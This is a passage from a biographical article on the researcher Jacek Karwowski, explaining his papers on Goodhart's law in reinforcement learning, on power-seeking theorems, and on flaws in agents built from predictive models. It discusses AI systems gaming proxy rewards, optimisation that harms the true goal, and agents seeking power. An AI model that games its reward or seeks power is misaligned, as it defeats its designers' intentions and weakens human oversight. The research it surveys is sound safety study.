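# Jacek Karwowski: career and research on proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

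## Education, early jobs and the move into AI safety

Jacek Karwowski is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Oxford who researches programming language theory and AI safety, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues studied what happens when developers train a system on a score that only roughly matches what they want. The paper is the best known of the nine listed in Karwowski's April 2026 CV, several of which are unrelated to AI safety.

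### Training on an imperfect score

The authors introduced the paper on 16 October 2023 with a forum post of the same title, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The post uses the example of a school that wants children to learn the material but can only observe their grades. Grades reflect understanding fairly well as long as nobody presses the pupils to do well on tests. Under pressure, pupils learn for the test or cheat, and their grades rise without much gain in understanding. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

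Reinforcement learning puts this kind of pressure on a machine by rewarding what it does, so that it comes to act in ways that earn more reward. The training changes the system's policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For the pupil, the policy would give the probability of studying, drilling old exam papers or doing nothing on a given evening. The true reward scores what people want, which in the school is understanding, while the proxy reward is the imperfect score that the trainers actually use, which is the grade. Researchers call a mismatch between the two reward misspecification. Such mismatches are normal even when engineers are careful because, as the abstract of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* points out, it is impractical to write a reward that perfectly captures a complex real-world task.

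A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows how a proxy can help at first and do damage later. Suppose a pupil can spend each evening in one of three ways. Real study adds 1 point of understanding and 2 marks, working through old exam papers adds 3 marks and no understanding, and doing nothing adds neither. The pupil starts with no preference among the three, and training then shifts the pupil's policy in whatever direction raises marks fastest.

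| | Idle | Study | Old papers | Marks per evening | Understanding per evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| No idle evenings left | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| End of training | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0 |

At first the pupil gives up idle evenings to study, and marks and understanding rise together. Once no idle evenings are left, the pupil can gain marks only by replacing study with past exam papers, so understanding falls to zero while marks keep rising. The paper treats Goodhart's law as a prediction of this pattern, in which optimising the proxy is worthwhile up to a critical point and harmful beyond it. Someone who watches only the marks will not notice when the pupil passes that point.

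### Warsaw, startups and trading firms

Karwowski came to this problem from pure mathematics. The CV begins with an internship at University College London in 2014–2015, on a platform for testing high-frequency trading algorithms. Karwowski then studied for a BSc in mathematics at the University of Warsaw from 2015 to 2018, with a thesis in category theory, the study of mathematical structures and the maps between them. From 2018 to 2021, Karwowski took two more degrees there at the same time, an MSc in mathematics and a BSc in computer science. The computer science thesis was a fast library for Apache Parquet, a file format for large tables of data.

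On a personal page, Karwowski also mentions two false starts, philosophy at Warsaw and medicine in Łódź. He describes the whole period as a preference for "BFS over DFS", programmers' shorthand for searching broadly before deeply.

In 2016–2017, Karwowski built language-processing models at Applica, a startup, shortly before the transformer (the design behind today's large language models) displaced most earlier methods. Karwowski then worked in 2017–2018 at Golem, a company whose platform lets people share computing power over the Ethereum blockchain network. Buyers on such a platform can't easily tell whether a stranger's machine really ran their job. Karwowski developed a probabilistic algorithm for checking the results and then, according to Karwowski's April 2024 CV, applied it to the search for good neural-network settings.

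In 2019 Karwowski interned at Microsoft, working on the back end of Office 365, and did a research internship at Indiana University. In 2020 Karwowski wrote programmers' tools for the simulation platform of G-Research, a firm that tries to predict movements in financial markets. Karwowski's last job before Oxford, in 2021–2022, was in volatility trading at Xantium, the algorithmic trading division of Tudor Corporation, building models and the code that executes trades. Non-disclosure agreements cover the details of the work at Microsoft and both trading firms, so little technical information about it is public.

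Karwowski's stay at Indiana led to his master's thesis, on the formal semantics of a reversible language, and to a paper at POPL 2022, a leading conference on the principles of programming languages. A reversible program can be run backwards because no step discards information, and on finite data every such program amounts to a reshuffling. In the paper, *Symmetries in Reversible Programming*, Choudhury, Karwowski and Sabry (2022) worked out exactly which equations are needed to decide whether two programs in one family of reversible languages do the same reshuffling, which settled a conjecture from 2016. For instance, given two routes from the order A, B, C to the order C, B, A, their method breaks each route into swaps of neighbouring letters, then simplifies by fixed rules until both become the same list. The method also works for the reversible circuits at the core of most quantum algorithms.

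### The Oxford doctorate

Karwowski began a doctorate (DPhil) at the University of Oxford in 2022. In August 2025, the department's page listed Luke Ong and Sam Staton as supervisors and placed Karwowski under the programming languages theme. By July 2026, Karwowski's own page named only Staton. The supervision may have changed, or the department's page may have been out of date.

The main publication in this line appeared at POPL 2024 and concerns probabilistic programs, which describe a statistical model by drawing random values and scoring how well they explain data. In *Probabilistic Programming Interfaces for Random Graphs*, Ackerman, Freer and colleagues (2023), a group of eight that included Karwowski and Staton, started from a language with just two operations on networks, creating a new random point and testing whether a link joins two points. A programmer could implement these by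 scattering points over a sphere and linking any two that lie close together, or by tossing a weighted coin for every pair. A program that tests whether three random points form a triangle works with either implementation. The researchers proved that every well-behaved implementation corresponds to a graphon, a symmetric function that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a probability, and that every graphon arises from some implementation.

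Both POPL papers belong to semantics, the branch of computer science that gives programs an exact mathematical meaning. Both are about which programs count as equal, regardless of how they run. The work consists entirely of proofs and is very different from training neural networks and observing their behavior.

In 2025 Karwowski spent time at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, working on links between probabilistic programming and information geometry, which treats families of probability distributions as curved spaces. Karwowski also wrote two papers with Frank Nielsen, from October 2025 and March 2026, on the geometry of a region of symmetric positive-definite matrices, which statisticians use to describe how several quantities vary together.

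### Steps into AI safety

Karwowski's CV of April 2024 listed probability theory and category theory as the doctorate's specialisation. Two years later, the CV listed information geometry, programming languages and AI safety instead. Karwowski had begun working on AI safety before that change, in the first year at Oxford.

From 2022 to 2025, Karwowski held a doctoral scholarship from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. His earlier CV links the scholarship to a round of awards dated February 2022. According to Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, that round totalled about $4.83 million over two years for people early in their careers. Karwowski's share is not public. Open Philanthropy described the programme as primarily funding graduate study. The "long-term future" in its name means the course of civilisation over millions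 of years or more, and preventing human extinction is one way of affecting it.

The scholarship is also the closest thing to evidence of why Karwowski moved into AI safety. In *Career development and transition funding*, which describes a later version of the programme, Open Philanthropy says it is particularly interested in careers that reduce risks from AI or biological catastrophes, and asks candidates to explain how the activity they want funded would lead to such a career. If the 2022 round required the same, Karwowski must have written such an explanation, but it has not been published, and neither the CVs nor the personal page give a reason. The dates are consistent with Karwowski wanting to work on AI risk before the doctorate or developing that interest during it.

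The first research project came through Oxford AI Safety Labs, where Karwowski worked in 2022–2023. The earlier CV describes the Labs as a programme to introduce students to technical research on AI safety, and links to the website of AI Safety Hub. In its summer 2023 round, AI Safety Hub had participants work unpaid for 12 weeks, in groups of three to five under a more senior researcher, and asked for a paper in the style of a machine-learning conference or workshop. Karwowski's project is not among the five from that summer, so the terms may have differed, but it also had a group of students working with a mentor, Joar Skalse, and it produced the Goodhart paper.

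Karwowski then joined the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (SERI MATS) in 2023. The programme places people who are new to alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, with an established researcher for a period of full-time work. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind mentored Karwowski on a project about how power-seeking could arise in models built to predict. Karwowski also co-wrote a 2024 workshop paper in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The paper has six authors, with Jett Janiak listed first on ML Anthology, and is about "stable regions" in language models, areas of a model's internal state within which small changes hardly affect the output.

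Karwowski was also teaching the subject by then. The earlier CV lists Karwowski as a facilitator on an introductory alignment course run by the Oxford AI Safety Society in early 2023, and the later one lists a teaching assistantship on a course with the same title in 2024. These could be two runs of the course or one run with a corrected date. Either way, the teaching began within months of the first research project, which may reflect how young the field was and how quickly its students became instructors.

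Karwowski has also supervised research since 2025. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches aspiring researchers with more experienced people who propose and lead a project. Karwowski led a team of six with backgrounds in computer science and mathematics on a project titled "Understanding and verifying the autoregressive conditioning hypothesis". An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, as language models do.

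When his Open Philanthropy funding ended, Karwowski moved to SynthStats, an Oxford project that combines the two halves of his research. It is funded by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which makes small awards called opportunity seeds for ambitious ideas outside its main programmes. ARIA's January 2025 call for proposals, *Opportunity Seeds*, offered between £10,000 and £500,000 for work on how mathematics could ensure that powerful AI systems interact safely with the real world. The agency expected to fund around ten proposals at first. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* now lists fifteen, including one led by Skalse.

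The full title of SynthStats is "GFlowNet-steered probabilistic program synthesis for safer AI". Program synthesis means getting a machine to write programs, in this case statistical models. A GFlowNet is a neural network that learns to generate many different candidates, producing high-scoring ones more often. The project needs both kinds of expertise in Karwowski's record, an understanding of what probabilistic programs mean and of what may go wrong when a machine searches for programs with high scores. ARIA names Staton, Nikolay Malkin and Younesse Kaddar as the project's leads, and Karwowski works on it as a researcher. All three leads are co-authors of *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026), on how such a search can raise a model's score without improving the model.

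University of Oxford's *SynthStats* lists the grant as running from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, so its scheduled period is over. In July 2026, Karwowski's page still described him as a fourth-year student funded by the grant. There has been no public sign since then that he has finished his doctorate or taken a new post.

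## The Goodhart paper with Joar Skalse: why optimising a proxy can backfire

Karwowski wrote *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* with Oliver Hayman, Xingjian Bai, Klaus Kiendlhofer, Charlie Griffin and Joar Skalse. All of them were at Oxford except Kiendlhofer, who worked independently. The MATS website also lists the paper, but the acknowledgements credit the Labs. Skalse mentored the group there, and the Labs funded the research.

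In 2022 Skalse and three colleagues proved that, whatever the environment and the true reward, no non-trivial proxy is certain to be safe from reward gaming, in which an agent raises its score in ways its designers did not intend. If no proxy is perfectly safe, it matters when a given proxy becomes harmful and whether training can stop before then. In 2023 Skalse and five others introduced STARC metrics, which measure how far apart two rewards are, and the Goodhart paper uses one of them.

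### Policies as points in a shape

The authors work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), mathematical models that consist of states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

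The sum runs over all steps t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight. Multiplying each entry in the list by the reward for that action in that state and adding up the results gives the policy's expected total reward.

This description simplifies the problem because a policy's total reward, which can depend on its action probabilities in a complicated way, is a weighted sum of the numbers in its occupancy measure. For any given reward, the direction of fastest increase is therefore the same everywhere. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube or a pyramid but often with many more dimensions. Its corners belong to policies that never choose at random. For the pupil with three ways to spend an evening, the polytope is a triangle with one corner for each.

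The distance between two rewards is the angle between their directions, measured within the polytope. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. At 90°, moving in the direction that increases one reward fastest leaves the other unchanged.

Suppose that training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. As long as the angle between the rewards is below 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits the boundary, where the probability of some action is zero and can't fall further. Training then follows the boundary in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

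A made-up two-dimensional example makes the turn easier to follow. Each policy is a point (x, y) in the region where 2x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ −1 and −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. The proxy reward is x and the true reward is x + y. On a map, the proxy points east and the true reward points north-east, 45° away. Training starts at (0, 0).

| Point on the path | Proxy reward, x | True reward, x + y | Alternative true reward, x − y |
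|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, −1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training moves east until it meets the slanted side of the region at (1, 0). From there it can get further east only by following that side, two units south for every unit east, to the corner at (1.5, −1). This raises the proxy by 0.5 but lowers the true reward by 0.5. If the true reward had been x − y, which is also 45° from the proxy, the same move would have raised it from 1 to 2.5, and someone who sees only the proxy can't tell the two cases apart.

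So hitting a boundary can lower the true reward, but it doesn't always. The true reward falls only if the angle between it and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the boundary. In the example that second angle is about 27°, so any true reward closer to the proxy than that would have kept rising. Karwowski and his co-authors also prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later boundaries therefore cross the path at closer to a right angle, and a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make the true reward fall, which is why harder optimisation is more dangerous.

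### How often the true reward falls

Earlier researchers had collected examples of agents exploiting bad rewards or had built faulty proxies by hand. Karwowski and colleagues wanted to know how common the rise and fall is in cases that nobody has hand-picked. They generated small artificial worlds of four types: plain square grids, grids with a cliff along the bottom edge that the agent may slip over, worlds with random transitions, and branching trees. In each world they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to produce ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last.

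For each proxy, they computed the policies that result from different amounts of optimisation pressure, from almost random behaviour to almost perfect pursuit of the proxy, rather than following a neural network through training. They used two standard ways of varying the pressure, and the choice made little difference. To measure how far the true reward fell, they rescaled it so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, then subtracted the final score from the highest score reached along the way. The result was positive, meaning that the true reward rose and then dropped, in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

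That percentage depends heavily on the experiment's design. Some of the ten proxies barely differ from the true reward, which lowers the percentage, but a drop of any size counts, which raises it, and small drops were much more common than large ones. A commenter on the authors' forum post called it "extremely dubious" to pick rewards uniformly at random, since random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart. The figure shows that the pattern can occur without a specially contrived proxy, but for these reasons it doesn't estimate how often real projects go wrong.

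The preprint of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes further experiments in an appendix, which changed one feature of the random worlds at a time. Proxies further from the true reward led to larger drops, as the geometry predicts, with a correlation of 0.29. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future also suffered slightly larger drops. The authors call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation is only −0.06. The number of states had no detectable effect. The authors take this as a reason to expect the same problem in more realistic settings, though that is a long extrapolation from worlds small enough to solve exactly.

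### Stopping before the fall

The authors' main remedy is to stop training early. Their rule needs one extra piece of information, an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The true reward may then lie anywhere in a cone of directions around the proxy. If the angle between the direction of training and the proxy, plus θ, comes to more than 90°, at least one reward in the cone is falling. Training should stop at the first step where

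(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction vector)

with distance and length both measured within the polytope. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, so a programmer should follow the formula in Corollary 1, which is the one above.)

In the example, θ is 45° and the proxy's vector has length 1, so the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.707. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way to (1, 0), so training continues. From there to (1.5, −1) it would gain only 0.447 per unit, so the rule stops training at (1, 0). Stopping there avoids a loss of 0.5 if the true reward is x + y, but forgoes a gain of 1.5 if it is x − y. If the proxy were known to be within 20° of the true reward, the threshold would be 0.342 and training would rightly continue past (1, 0).

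The authors prove that no other stopping point on such a path has a better worst case. They also derive a method that searches all policies, not just those on the path, for the one with the best worst case. It rewards movement in the proxy's direction and discourages movement to the side with a penalty that grows with θ. In the example, it also selects (1, 0). Their experiments cover only early stopping.

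In those experiments the rule removed every drop, apart from 320 data points where numerical errors left no usable result. It also gave up a lot of true reward, which the authors found somewhat surprising:

| Type of world | Average true reward lost | Median true reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids, random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids, rewards that favour one path | 41% | 36–37% |
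| Cliff grids | 44% | 42–44% |

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. Some lost all their true reward, while others ended up with more than they would have had without the rule. Even where the proxy did cause a drop, stopping early often lost more true reward than it saved. The authors fitted a line to those runs, and on that line early stopping breaks even only when the drop it prevents is about a fifth of the range between the worst policy and the best, although individual runs scatter widely around it. They advise using the rule where avoiding a drop matters more than good performance. For most other purposes, making the proxy more accurate would probably help more, since losses were smaller when θ was small.

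The rule may be more useful for deciding when to gather more information about the true reward, so that the trainers can improve the proxy and resume training. In the example, they could find out at (1, 0) whether north is good or bad. If it is good, training could head for (0.5, 1), where x + y reaches its maximum of 1.5, and if it is bad, training could continue to (1.5, −1), where x − y reaches 2.5. Karwowski and his co-authors prove that repeating this process leads to the best policy for the true reward, assuming a source of ever better proxies, each with a reliable limit on its remaining error. They do not test the process in practice.

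### Does the geometry fit real cases?

In a comment on the forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth praised the mathematics but thought the post missed the central problem. If a proxy is everywhere within a small amount ε of the true reward, the policy that maximises the proxy can fall short of the best possible result by at most 2ε. He therefore argued that close approximations are fairly harmless, and that Goodhart's law causes harm when a proxy stops resembling the goal at all. One of his examples is a British bounty on dead snakes. The number of dead snakes was a decent measure of progress until people began farming snakes to collect the bounty, after which it no longer measured anything the British wanted.

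One of the authors largely accepted this and traced the disagreement to the meaning of "close". The angle in the paper gives equal weight to every action in every state, including those that agents have rarely tried. Two rewards can therefore be similar for ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by this measure.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a proxy that correlates strongly with true quality but scores the worst output highest. A text generator produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a rare third output 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while the proxy gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the generator's normal output, the correlation between quality and proxy is about 0.88. If the three outputs are counted equally, as Karwowski and colleagues do, the two rewards are at exactly 90°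 to each other.

The theory can therefore handle snake farms, but only if whoever sets θ has allowed for them. Someone who estimated θ before the first farm opened would have set it too low, and the authors acknowledge that the rule may then do no better than ordinary training. They suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy, or asking experts to judge the true reward directly. Neither helps much with behaviour that nobody has seen yet. When a commenter asked how anyone could be certain of an upper limit on θ, nobody in the thread answered. The "provable" safety in the authors' summary thus depends on a number that may be very hard to get, and one reader objected to the word "provable" for a similar reason. The guarantee also covers only a policy's average result, so individual runs can still go badly.

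Another commenter suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. The commenter gave the example of a video game where the proxy rewards Mario for moving right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits rises with the proxy. Once Mario learns to jump, that reward falls. A rule that protected every such reward would have to stop training before the first obstacle. A reader who had given feedback on the paper replied that a limit on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The reply is correct, but it makes the rule depend even more on θ, and the same reader was unimpressed by the existing ideas for finding θ. The measured losses suggest that the commenter was too pessimistic about random worlds, where the median loss was close to zero, but much more accurate about cliff grids.

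### Language models and later work

The most important objection for current AI is that training a language model may look nothing like a steady climb through a polytope. A commenter who had used the same geometry to prove theorems about power-seeking raised it and warned against assuming that the paper explains such training. Karwowski and his co-authors expect most training methods to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent, but they do not test this on neural networks.

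The same rise and fall can occur in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy on its labels. Optimising against the proxy eventually lowered the gold-standard score, though less so when the proxy was larger or had more training data. This fits the claim that a more accurate proxy is safer, but it does not show that a boundary caused the decline.

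A rival explanation concerns errors in the proxy instead of the limits on the policy. If very large errors are common enough, most of the highest-scoring outcomes will be ones the proxy has badly overrated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the problem, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form in which it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the usual assumption that a proxy's errors are unrelated to the goal, and still found a case where large errors lead to over-optimisation. The error-based explanation is closer to Wentworth's view, since it traces the problem to extreme cases where the proxy fails.

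A recent experiment on legal reasoning looks more like the weak form. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward hovered around zero. In the polytope picture, a proxy at 90° to the true reward would behave roughly this way. Because the true reward never rose, a stopping rule could have saved computing time but not improved the model.

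*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the idea that moderate optimisation can beat both extremes. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A less capable agent can improve on the status quo even with a simple proxy. The paper therefore proposes limiting what the agent can do, whereas Karwowski and colleagues would limit how long it trains.

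*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is the nearest thing to a successor. It also has the agent train against the worst reward compatible with what its designers know. Karwowski and colleagues had warned that estimating occupancy measures from sample runs may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The newer method offers a way around that problem by training a second model to estimate how the agent's behaviour differs from a reference policy's, then working out the worst-case reward from that estimate. Designers still have to know how closely the proxy tracks the true reward. Nobody seems to have published a test of the original stopping rule on a language model.

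## Power-seeking and agents built from predictive models

On 12 January 2023, nine months before presenting the Goodhart paper, Karwowski published *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* on the Alignment Forum. The post discusses the worry that agents might seek power whatever reward they pursue, and criticises a well-known attempt to turn that worry into a theorem. It is listed on LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page.

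### What "most" rewards means

The theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who proved that in many MDPs it is optimal for most rewards to seek power by keeping options open. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average, over a range of rewards it might have:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best possible total reward from s − reward in s itself]

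The average is over a probability distribution of rewards, and γ again sets how quickly later steps lose weight. Subtracting the reward in s leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot is either off or on. Once off, it stays off. When on, it can move into room A or room B and stay there. If the reward for each of these three outcomes is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of being on is 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

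This ranking depends on the distribution. If only being off ever earned a reward, being off would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore prove statements about "most" distributions, defining "most" by shuffling rewards between states. Suppose the robot's three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off has the top reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so being on gives more power in four of the six. The count is the same for any three different numbers. For any starting distribution, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the other.

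Karwowski objected that this is far from the ordinary meaning of "most", which would be that, under a reasonable, broad prior over all distributions of rewards, being on gives more power with probability above one half. Shuffling compares cases only within each set of six and doesn't account for how likely each case is. Karwowski therefore thought the approach was, in a certain sense, "proving the thesis by assuming the conclusion". Karwowski also objected that the shuffles don't account for the structure of the MDP, so they swap the rewards of states that play quite different roles.

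Suppose the robot's trainers give the off state the top reward nine times out of ten. Being on then gives more power only a tenth of the time, but shuffling still counts four cases to two in its favour. If the prior treated all three outcomes alike, every order would be equally likely and the two ways of counting would agree. The objection therefore matters when something favours particular states, as training is supposed to do.

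Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection with a human example. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to reassign the values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make a life of crime any more likely.

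Thorstad also replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most rewards then favour going to Dreamland. The count therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, so it seems a weak basis for predicting what a real system would do.

### The search for a better prior

Karwowski tried to replace shuffling with a real probability. Probability theory can't assign a probability to every set, so Karwowski first proved that the set of distributions for which one state has at least as much power as another is measurable, meaning that it can have a probability. For any single reward, the best possible total is the largest of finitely many weighted sums, one for each policy that never chooses at random, and such a maximum is measurable. Karwowski used the Giry monad, a construction from category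 theory, to show that averaging over a distribution preserves this property.

The proof leaves open which prior to use. Karwowski tried two and reported that both failed:

- The first came from applying the Giry monad to the uniform distribution over rewards. Every distribution it can produce puts all its weight on one reward, so the calculation reduces to drawing a single reward at random.
- The second was a Dirichlet process, a standard way to draw random distributions around a chosen centre. With the uniform distribution as the centre, the average result was just the uniform distribution again. The process also produces only distributions concentrated on separate points, whereas Karwowski wanted to include smooth ones.

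Both priors treat all states alike, so neither could have overturned Turner's ranking anyway.

The obvious alternative, a prior that spreads probability evenly over all distributions, does not exist, as Karwowski explained in a comment under the post. Half of a line segment should get probability 1/2, a quarter of a square should get 1/4, and each further dimension halves the probability again, so in infinitely many dimensions every such piece gets zero. Karwowski hoped to shrink the space by treating some rewards as equivalent, as the angle in the Goodhart paper later did. There seems to have been no follow-up on the prior itself.

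Turner and colleagues had already pointed to the lack of a uniform prior when answering a review of their paper. Their definition also avoids the need to defend a particular prior, because the theorem holds for any starting distribution. A commenter on Karwowski's post had accepted the definition partly because they doubted anyone could find a better one.

Turner has since raised a more basic problem in a warning added to an earlier post explaining the theory. Turner says it is a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. During training, a reward strengthens or weakens whatever produced the agent's behaviour, and the resulting agent need not want reward at all. If so, Karwowski's repair would not have been enough, because even a perfect prior over rewards would not show what trained agents are likely to want.

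Turner still likes the theorems, and with Prasad Tadepalli extended them to agents that do not act optimally. But in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), Turner argues that anyone who predicts bad outcomes from AI "must take a stance on how AI will tend to select plans". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power. Turner adds that the argument does not show that advanced AI is safe.

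### Why a good predictor can be a bad agent

In his SERI MATS project with Krakovna, who had co-written a paper extending Turner's theorems, Karwowski studied how one kind of system selects actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), by Douglas, Karwowski, Chan Bae, Andis Draguns and Krakovna, examines what happens when someone turns a model trained to predict behaviour into an agent.

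A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess if someone makes whatever move it predicts. Douglas and colleagues describe two reasons why this player can be much worse than the grandmaster, even if the predictions are as good as the data allow. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts its training data correctly.

The first fault is auto-suggestive delusion, which Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed in 2021. For example, a stock trader with private information might buy before every rise and sell before every fall. A model trained on records of the trades and profits, but not on the private information, correctly learns that the trader buys half the time and sells half the time, and that a profit always follows.

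When the model does the trading, it buys or sells at random and makes a profit only half the time, yet it predicts a profit every time. It treats its own purchases as evidence that the price will rise, as the trader's purchases were, even though its own are random. The authors suggest that something similar happens when a language model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. The guess becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next words, and the model may treat it as evidence that Maxwell was the author.

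The second fault, which the paper introduces, is predictor-policy incoherence. An agent with this fault chooses as if a less competent player will make its later moves. In the paper's example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The best opening is therefore a diamond, if the player follows it with two more.

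Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them open with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to pick two more and win, which is 1/8 of all players. The other half open with a heart, and half of those win, which is 1/4 of all players. So 1/3 of the winners opened with a diamond, and a model asked for a winner's moves will open with a diamond only 1/3 of the time.

That is a correct prediction about the random players but a poor way to play. If the model opened with a diamond, it would be certain to win, because it would always pick two more, as every winner who opened that way did. Its choice of opening reflects the random players' later mistakes, which it would not make.

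### Retraining on the agent's own games

Both faults shrink when developers retrain the model on what happens when it acts. For incoherence, the idealised procedure is to let the agent play, keep the games it wins and train the next version to imitate them. The paper works out only the first 1/3 for the card game, but its definition of retraining also gives the later figures:

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
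|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked for a winner's moves | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

In the first round, the model opens with a diamond 1/3 of the time and wins all of those games. It opens with a heart 2/3 of the time and wins half of those, which is also 1/3 of all games. Half of its wins therefore start with a diamond, and the next version copies that proportion. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, from 1:1 to 2:1 and then 4:1.

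Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite MDPs this process approaches an optimal policy, as long as the original players had some chance of taking every action in every state. If no player had ever opened with a diamond, there would be no such games to learn from.

They tested the fix for delusion on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for the first ten switches were always the same, and those for the last five changed from game to game. The model was trained on experts who knew the whole code and always opened the lock on the first try. It therefore predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches, even though its settings were guesses. The researchers measured how far its predicted chances of success were from the true ones, with zero meaning a perfect match. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with the failures labeled, reduced this measure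 from 1.386 to 0.177.

However, the model's success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the main benefit was that it predicted success less confidently. The experts' games were still useful, since a model that learned only from random play opened the lock about 0.05% of the time.

For incoherence the researchers used noughts and crosses. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, asked it for winning play against an opponent who moved at random, and retrained it twice on games it had played that way. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. They measured incoherence by how much the model's probabilities changed when they asked for a win:

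| Model asked to win | Score moving first | Incoherence moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 4.48 | 0.62 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 4.63 | 0.68 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, mostly in the first round, but incoherence fell and then rose again. When the model moved first, incoherence ended slightly above where it started. This is consistent with the theory, under which incoherence is guaranteed to vanish only in the limit of endless retraining. But it means the experiment can't show that lower incoherence caused the better play. Practice against a weak opponent might have improved the model's play for other reasons.

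These are small models playing artificial games, and the paper leaves tests on full-scale language models to future work. It notes that common methods for turning language models into assistants also train them on their own outputs. If language models have both faults, this training should reduce those faults and make the models more capable agents.

That could reduce safety. An incoherent agent tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, and gaining power probably requires such a plan, although the paper does not test this. The paper suggests that developers might keep the faults, or design training data to produce them, so that a powerful model stays mistaken about what it could achieve.

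### Separating incoherence from poor play

The 2024 measure conflates failing to anticipate one's own behaviour with failing to play as well as possible. It compares an agent's policy with the policy it would follow if asked for success. The two policies differ for any agent that sometimes picks a worse action, even one that predicts its own later moves perfectly.

Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, separate them. The paper appeared at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, and the authors thank Krakovna, Skalse, Staton and participants in SPAR for comments. Under the new definition, one first works out how good each action is if the agent's own policy makes all the later choices. A rule then turns these values into probabilities, giving better actions at least as much probability as worse ones. The agent is coherent if its policy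 already matches the result. The main rule in the paper is

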